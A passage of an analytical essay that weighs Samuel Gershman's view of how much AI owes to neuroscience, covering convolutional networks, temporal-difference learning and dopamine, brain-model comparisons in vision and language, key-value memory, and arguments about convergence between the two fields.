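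"Contradicted" therefore seems too strong for most of Gershman's evidence, though exact copies do conflict with the growth of the receptive fields. Fukushima did not cite the 1974 paper, but he did cite a 1977 paper by Hubel and Wiesel on the same repeating units, and he stated that identical connections were a hypothesis. Gershman also lists sensitivity to motion and preference for one eye among the properties that the networks dropped, but every model leaves things out, and neither property would help much in recognizing still images of digits.

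His claim about which part of the design mattered most is better supported. In the worked example, restricting each output to a small area cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and sharing the filter cuts it by a further factor of 576. The recordings could have suggested restricting the area, but they gave no reason to make the filters identical.

Hassabis and colleagues say that recordings of simple and complex cells "directly inspired" several operations in modern convolutional networks, including pooling that keeps only the strongest input. This is fair for pooling in general, since Fukushima modelled C-cells on complex cells, although Le Cun and colleagues averaged the inputs instead of keeping the strongest. Gershman discusses only simple cells, so he leaves out pooling, the part of the design with the strongest case for having come from the brain.

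### Learning from the next prediction

The research behind reinforcement learning, by contrast, was mostly on behaviour. In conditioning experiments, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. In second-order conditioning, the experimenter first teaches the animal that a tone predicts food, and then presents a light before the tone without giving any food. The animal starts responding to the light, although food has never followed it.

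The leading theory of the 1970s, by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, could not explain this. In their theory, an animal compares the food it gets on a trial with the total predicted by all the signals on that trial. Here the tone predicts food but none arrives, so according to the theory the light should become a sign that no food is coming.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning divides the trial into moments and updates each prediction of future reward from the next one:

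error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The learner then multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to its current prediction. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the tone has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the tone follows the light, there is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The tone's prediction in effect serves as a reward, raising the light's value by a tenth of the error, from 0 to 0.09.

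Nothing then follows the tone, so its error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and its value falls to 0.9. On the second trial the light's value therefore rises by slightly less, to 0.162. If the trials continue without food, the light's value peaks at about 0.35 after nine or ten trials and then declines. In animals, too, second-order conditioning tends to fade if the food never returns.

The rule has a mathematical justification as well. The prediction is meant to equal all future reward, with each step of delay discounted by another factor of γ:

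V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This sum is the first reward plus γ times the same sum starting one step later, so if the predictions are correct, the error in the TD rule will average zero. Mathematicians had been using equations of this form to plan sequences of decisions since the 1950s. Conditioning experiments can show that animals behave as if they followed the equation, but they do not supply the equation itself.

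### The argument from dates

Gershman compares Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's first major paper on conditioning, published in 1981, with their 1990 book chapter, which drew on largely the same experiments. Only the chapter used the TD algorithm. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto might have been expected to invent TD learning in 1981. In between, they slowly worked out what problem a reinforcement learner has to solve, and the answer then improved their models of animals.

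Hassabis and colleagues say instead that the development of TD methods was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. They call second-order conditioning the most important example and cite the 1981 paper for it.

The dates support Gershman's argument less than he suggests. The model in the 1981 paper already learned from the change in its own output between one moment and the next, which is the central idea of TD learning. The later algorithm added the discount γ and a separate term for reward, which allowed it to predict total future reward. These additions took less than nine years. By 1983 Sutton, Barto and Charles Anderson had used a version of the algorithm to balance a pole on a moving cart, and Sutton published a general analysis in 1988.

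His test is also very demanding. Scientists often need years to work out what a puzzling result implies, so a result may have been important to them even if the delay was long. Still, the data alone were not enough. Psychologists had known about second-order conditioning since Pavlov, and none of them had produced the TD algorithm.

In their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto trace TD learning partly to the psychological idea of a secondary reinforcer, a signal that becomes rewarding because it has accompanied a natural reward such as food. They write that theories of animal learning strongly influenced their early work, as did Harry Klopf, who had proposed that individual neurons seek some inputs and avoid others, much as animals seek pleasure and avoid pain. The Association for Computing Machinery, which announced their Turing Award in March 2025, also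 said that observations from psychology had motivated them.

This supports what Hassabis and colleagues say about the influence of animal research, and Gershman seems to give that research too little credit when he calls the inspiration weak. But he is right that biology in the narrower sense contributed little. Klopf's idea was speculation about neurons, not a discovery. Sutton and Barto knew of research on how sea slugs' neurons change with experience, and considered whether their rules were biologically plausible, but the main evidence about dopamine came only in the 1990s.

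### Problems and solutions

Part of the dispute is about which field should get the credit. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience broadly enough to count TD learning as one of its successes, but under a narrower definition the credit goes to psychology. This matters because the example is a good reason for AI researchers to read about animal behaviour, but a poor reason to expect that recording from more neurons will lead to new algorithms.

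The two sides also differ on what counts as inspiration. Gershman asks whether the algorithm came from the data, and concludes that engineers had to solve the problem first. For Hassabis and colleagues, it is enough that research on animals started the investigation. Both descriptions fit TD learning fairly well. Conditioning experiments gave Sutton and Barto a problem and a hint that one prediction could be used to train another. The mathematics showed why this idea worked and how to apply it to problems that no animal faces.

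Engineers already wanted machines that could recognise a shape in any position, so the problem that convolutional networks address did not come from physiology. But Fukushima got part of the solution from Hubel and Wiesel, which is more than Gershman's account of simple cells would suggest.

Researchers might have found both methods without studying animals. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 already adjusted its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of later ones. Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that Samuel made no reference to animal learning, and that they recognised the connection with his program only after their own early work, which had drawn on the study of animals.

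## How AI models have shaped neuroscience

TD learning came partly from research on animals, and in the 1990s it became a theory of what dopamine does in the brain. Gershman thinks ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. Pouget leaned toward the same view when he suggested paying AI researchers to help neuroscience.

*Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), an analysis in The Transmitter of citations between the two fields, describes AI's recent achievements as owing neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles. One of two replies in The Transmitter suggested tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields, because citations may miss some of that influence. The other pointed to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience. Citation counts can't establish what effect an idea had on the other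 field, so it helps to look at particular cases.

### Dopamine

By the mid-1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had spent years recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, theorists who knew TD learning, saw that the recordings resembled the error in the TD rule. In a 1997 paper, the three proposed that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously predicted.

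For a reward of 1, and leaving out the discount for delay, the rule gives these errors:

| Event | Error | Typical dopamine neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fires more |
| A cue that predicts the reward appears without warning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fires more |
| The predicted reward arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Does not change |
| The predicted reward fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fires less |

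*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded cells behaved this way. Psychologists already had the idea of a prediction error, which was the basis of Rescorla and Wagner's theory of conditioning. But their theory treated each trial as a single event, so it could not explain why a neuron's response moves from the reward to the cue. AI contributed TD learning, which could explain the shift because it compares predictions from one moment to the next.

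A resemblance does not prove that dopamine drives learning. Better evidence came from blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue added alongside the first, because the outcome is no surprise and there is no error to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues later used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue. Dudhabhate and Costa note that this confirmed a key prediction of the theory.

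Other results fit less well. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't signal anything like a reward prediction error. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, including Gershman, reported in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected, which a single number for reward can't represent.

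Researchers also found in 2013 that dopamine release ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be zero. Gershman proposed an explanation in 2014. If the animal's prediction is the square of its closeness to the goal, it rises over four steps from 0 to 1, 4, 9 and 16. Without discounting, the error at each step is the increase in the prediction, so it also ramps up, from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. This makes the theory fit the ramps, but only by adding an assumption about how animals represent distance. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the ramps depend on the time between trials, which no TD explanation clearly predicts.

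A more serious challenge concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group of 19 mice waited 60 seconds between trials, and another 19 waited 600 seconds. The first group took 94 trials on average to learn, excluding two mice that never did, and the second took 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, although the first received about ten times as many rewards. The dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

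TD learning does not predict that learning per trial should grow in exact proportion to the time between rewards, although a theorist could set the learning rate, a free parameter, ten times higher for the second group. Burke and colleagues favour a retrospective theory, in which each reward prompts the animal to learn which cues came before it.

Gershman is on the other side of this dispute. He co-authored a study, led by Lechen Qian, in which experimenters weakened a learned association by adding rewards. The association weakened less when the added rewards had their own cue, and Qian and colleagues took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation. Animals may treat different cues for the same reward as alike, which would protect the original association.

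The finding that many dopamine neurons signal something like a reward prediction error has held up very well. It is less certain that the brain computes this error by TD learning. Still, the theory has been precise enough for researchers to find where it fails, and it continues to suggest experiments. For example, *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that an agent could choose its goals by the prediction error it expects from them, and raises the question of whether dopamine helps cause such choices.

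### Vision

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same images. They take the activity of the units in one layer of the network and find the weighted sum that best predicts a neuron's response. They then test the prediction on images they did not use to find the weights.

Even a perfect model would not predict every response, because a neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image. The noise ceiling is the most that any model could explain from the image alone. If S is the variance in a neuron's true average response from image to image, N is the variance between repeated viewings of one image, and researchers average n viewings, then

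ceiling = S / (S + N/n)

If N is four times S, the ceiling is 20% of the variance for a single viewing, 50% for an average of four viewings, and 95% for an average of 80. A model that explains 30% of the variance in an average of four viewings therefore explains 60% of the variance that any model could explain.

Gershman, citing a 2021 study by Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues, writes that recent models predict neurons' responses in early visual areas only slightly better than an untrained network does, and remain well below the noise ceiling. An untrained network can do fairly well because it has so many units that some weighted sum of them will often track a neuron's responses, even if the network has learned nothing.

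More encouragingly, Zhuang and colleagues' main result was that networks trained without labelled images, mostly by learning to tell images apart, predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas at least as well as networks trained with labels. The best earlier models had learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs, which no infant receives. The new method even produced brain-like responses when the team trained it on video from cameras worn by young children. Engineers had developed this kind of learning for their own purposes, and it gave neuroscientists a more believable account of how a visual system might develop.

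Gershman ends his essay by remarking optimistically that algorithms built for engineering often turn out to be good models of the brain. This may be becoming less true of vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks with primates on three benchmarks. The match used to improve as networks became more accurate, but it has levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as they reached or passed human accuracy. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks may now rely on visual strategies that primates don't use.

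In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared six convolutional networks and two transformers with EEG recordings from ten people. The test set had 200 images, each shown 80 times. The early and middle layers of both kinds of network predicted the recordings about equally well. In the deepest layers, the convolutional networks did much worse, while the transformers kept most of their accuracy. Two convolutional networks of the same design, one trained without labels and one with them, performed almost the same, with correlations of 0.673 and 0.670.

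One of the convolutional networks, CORnet-S, has layers named after successive areas of the visual cortex. Its deepest layer did as badly as those of the other convolutional networks, so copying the brain's anatomy, at least in this form, did not make the network more like the brain. Transformers, whose design came from translation software, did better. But an earlier brain-scanning study by Conwell and colleagues compared the best layer of each network and found that transformers and convolutional networks did about equally well under matched training. The advantage of transformers may depend on which layers one compares.

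### Language and memory

Transformers have influenced neuroscience most in research on language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models against brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. The best transformers explained nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, but scores on other language tasks did not show this relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the brain's language system is probably also built for prediction.

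Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found a flaw in the test. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together in time are similar. Researchers had split sentences at random between the fitting and testing sets, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage ended up in both. With this split, a predictor based only on which recordings were close in time beat the language models. When Feghhi's team kept neighbouring sentences together, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the models explained in the main dataset. This removes much of the evidence that transformers work like the brain, though it doesn't rule out that the brain predicts words.

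Mariya Toneva describes a similar trap in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they have never processed a sound. Her team suspected the reason was that words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict that activity. She points out that her team caught the error only because researchers already understood the auditory cortex fairly well.

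Gershman has also used ideas from transformers himself. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that the brain stores each memory in two parts. The value is the content of the memory and the key is its address, much as the index of a book helps a reader to find a page without containing what is on it. A cue, called the query, retrieves

v̂ = Σ_n α_n v_n

where v_n is the value of memory n, and α_n depends on how well the query matches that memory's key. In a transformer, the α_n add up to 1, so this is the same weighted average as in the attention mechanism. If the query matches two keys almost equally well, the result is a blend of two memories. A system can avoid such confusion by learning keys that are far apart, without changing the values.

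Older models of memory mostly use the same pattern for storage and retrieval, so they can't optimise the two separately. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores the keys and that the neocortex stores the values. This would fit evidence that people often fail to retrieve memories that are still stored.

The history of key-value memory is less one-sided than Gershman's essay might suggest. He and his colleagues trace it to an early model by Teuvo Kohonen, which psychologists later applied to human memory, and they acknowledge that others had proposed similar divisions of labour in the brain. They also describe key-value memories as "loosely inspired by the brain". Machine learning added a common mathematical form and ways to learn the keys.

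Gershman and colleagues call their links to biology speculative, and it is still unclear how neurons would carry out the calculation. One proposal gives part of the job to astrocytes, which are not neurons. In another model, the same hippocampal patterns serve as both keys and values, which does not fit the proposed division of labour. They also describe a proof that any linear layer trained in the usual way is equivalent to a key-value memory. The idea is therefore so general that finding a part of the brain that fits it would explain little about how that part works.

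### Objections to AI models of the brain

People have long compared the brain to the latest technology. Descartes compared nerves to the pipes of mechanical fountains, and later writers compared them to telegraph wires and then telephone exchanges. Neural networks may be only the newest comparison. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, describe them as "emergent arbiters of the zeitgeist" in the sciences of mind and brain. Romain Brette, in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), argues that a brain can't literally be a computer, because nobody can program it.

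This is a good reason for caution, but neural networks, unlike fountains, began as models of neurons. More importantly, a fashionable comparison can still produce a testable theory. For example, TD learning makes predictions that can be tested, and Burke's results in mice count against its usual form.

Another objection is that predicting the brain is different from understanding it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams, including groups at Meta and Stanford, are spending tens of millions of dollars on large models that learn to predict brain activity. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares such models to the ancient system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets for centuries without explaining them. It describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer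 on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The model predicted future positions very accurately, but when the team trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its predictions implied different laws for different parts of the data.

A model that predicts well can still be useful for research, because scientists can run experiments on it that they could not run on a person. Toneva ran one such experiment when she disrupted a model's information about word length. She recommends treating AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies, since nobody designed them to test a theory of the brain and researchers have to discover how they work.

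Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to calling artificial networks "model organisms" in *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026). He thinks the term could distort funding priorities and that it leaves out how much a shared evolutionary history explains. A finding in mice is more likely to hold for people because both species inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor. Artificial networks have no such ancestor, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise notes that they lack true inheritance and the constraints of biological development.

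Coutanche seems right about this difference. If a mouse and a network both behave like a person, there is more reason to expect that the mouse uses the same mechanism as the person. Toneva's experiments don't depend on the name, though, and she agrees that the models don't reflect the brain's anatomy or evolution. She wants to narrow the gap by training them further on brain recordings.

### Convergence

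Gershman recommends that AI researchers look for convergence between engineering and neuroscience rather than ignore the brain. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, this counts in the algorithm's favour.

Gershman says that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It isn't necessary because weight sharing works very well in computers, even though the brain has no obvious way to keep distant connections identical. It isn't sufficient because evolution had to work with cells and a small energy supply, so the brain's solution may be a poor one for a machine. He thinks convergence is most useful when AI benchmarks can't separate the existing algorithms, because the brain can serve as one more benchmark.

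He also warns against reducing the brain to a single number that engineers can optimise. His warning applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The research on language supports him. An engineer who had tried to maximise the score in the 2021 study might have ended up with a model that was very good at tracking which sentences were close together.

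Gershman's main example is the randomness of neural activity. Theorists have suggested that it helps the brain escape poor solutions, represent probabilities by sampling, explore, or avoid learning accidental details. Most of these ideas came from engineering. But the fact that neurons are noisy can't support them all equally, and some of the noise may have no function. His other example, energy use, is more convincing because it gives engineers a definite goal.

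Gershman's own argument also creates a difficulty. If there is no innocent eye, neuroscientists will tend to find what their theories lead them to look for. When those theories come from AI, a match with the brain is not an independent check on AI.

How much this matters depends on how easily a match could have arisen by other means. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the brain uses some algorithm, and that researchers would report a match 90% of the time if it does. If they would report one only 10% of the time when it doesn't, a match raises the probability to 90%. If their methods are so flexible that they would report one 60% of the time when it doesn't, a match raises the probability only to 60%.

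Modellers can build the result they are looking for into a network, as research on grid cells shows. These cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. Several teams had reported that networks trained to navigate develop similar units by themselves. Fiete and two colleagues at MIT then examined more than 11,000 such networks, as Anne Trafton describes in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*. Most learned to navigate, but few developed grid-like units, and those that did needed particular settings with little basis in biology.

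The dopamine work does better on this test. Schultz's team had not made its recordings to look for TD errors, so the original match is hard to attribute to wishful searching. Later work was more exposed to that problem. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model in tasks the model can solve, and that its limits appear only in other tasks. They also suspect that the theory's influence led people to treat dopamine neurons as all alike for so long. Even so, researchers who knew the theory well found the ramps and the differences between cells, so their expectations did not determine what they saw.

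Convergence can fall short of full independence for another reason, which Gershman does not discuss. Sutton and Barto drew on animal learning when they developed TD methods, and Fukushima copied the arrangement of simple and complex cells. If neuroscientists later find that brains resemble these algorithms, part of the resemblance may come from this borrowing. A later match is stronger evidence of convergence when the brain inspired the algorithm only loosely, so Gershman's view of history helps his case.

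### The complexity of single cells

In May 2025 Gershman told Yohan John, in *On Cellular Complexity and the Future of Biological Intelligence*, that researchers usually treat a neuron as a simple element that becomes intelligent only in combination with others. This approach has produced useful technology, he said, but real cells are far more complicated. He thinks their complexity may not matter for intelligence, or it may be essential to it.

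Gershman's laboratory studies *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that produces electrical impulses like a neuron's and shows learned behaviour similar to that of animals. *Stentor* has no synapses, the connections between neurons where most neuroscientists think learning takes place. He believes that some of the brain's learning mechanisms evolved from older ones inside cells.

None of this contradicts his essay, where he had already written that early sensory areas might hold "interesting secrets" and that nobody knew which biological details mattered. He was also talking about how biology works and did not say that AI needs more complicated units. He approaches *Stentor* with a question in mind, in keeping with his argument about the innocent eye.

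But the interview shows that engineers can use convergence only to check algorithms they have already thought of. If cells learn in some way that no engineer has proposed, someone will have to work out the principle from biology first. Gershman's work on *Stentor* allows for that possibility, which is much closer to what advocates of NeuroAI hope for.
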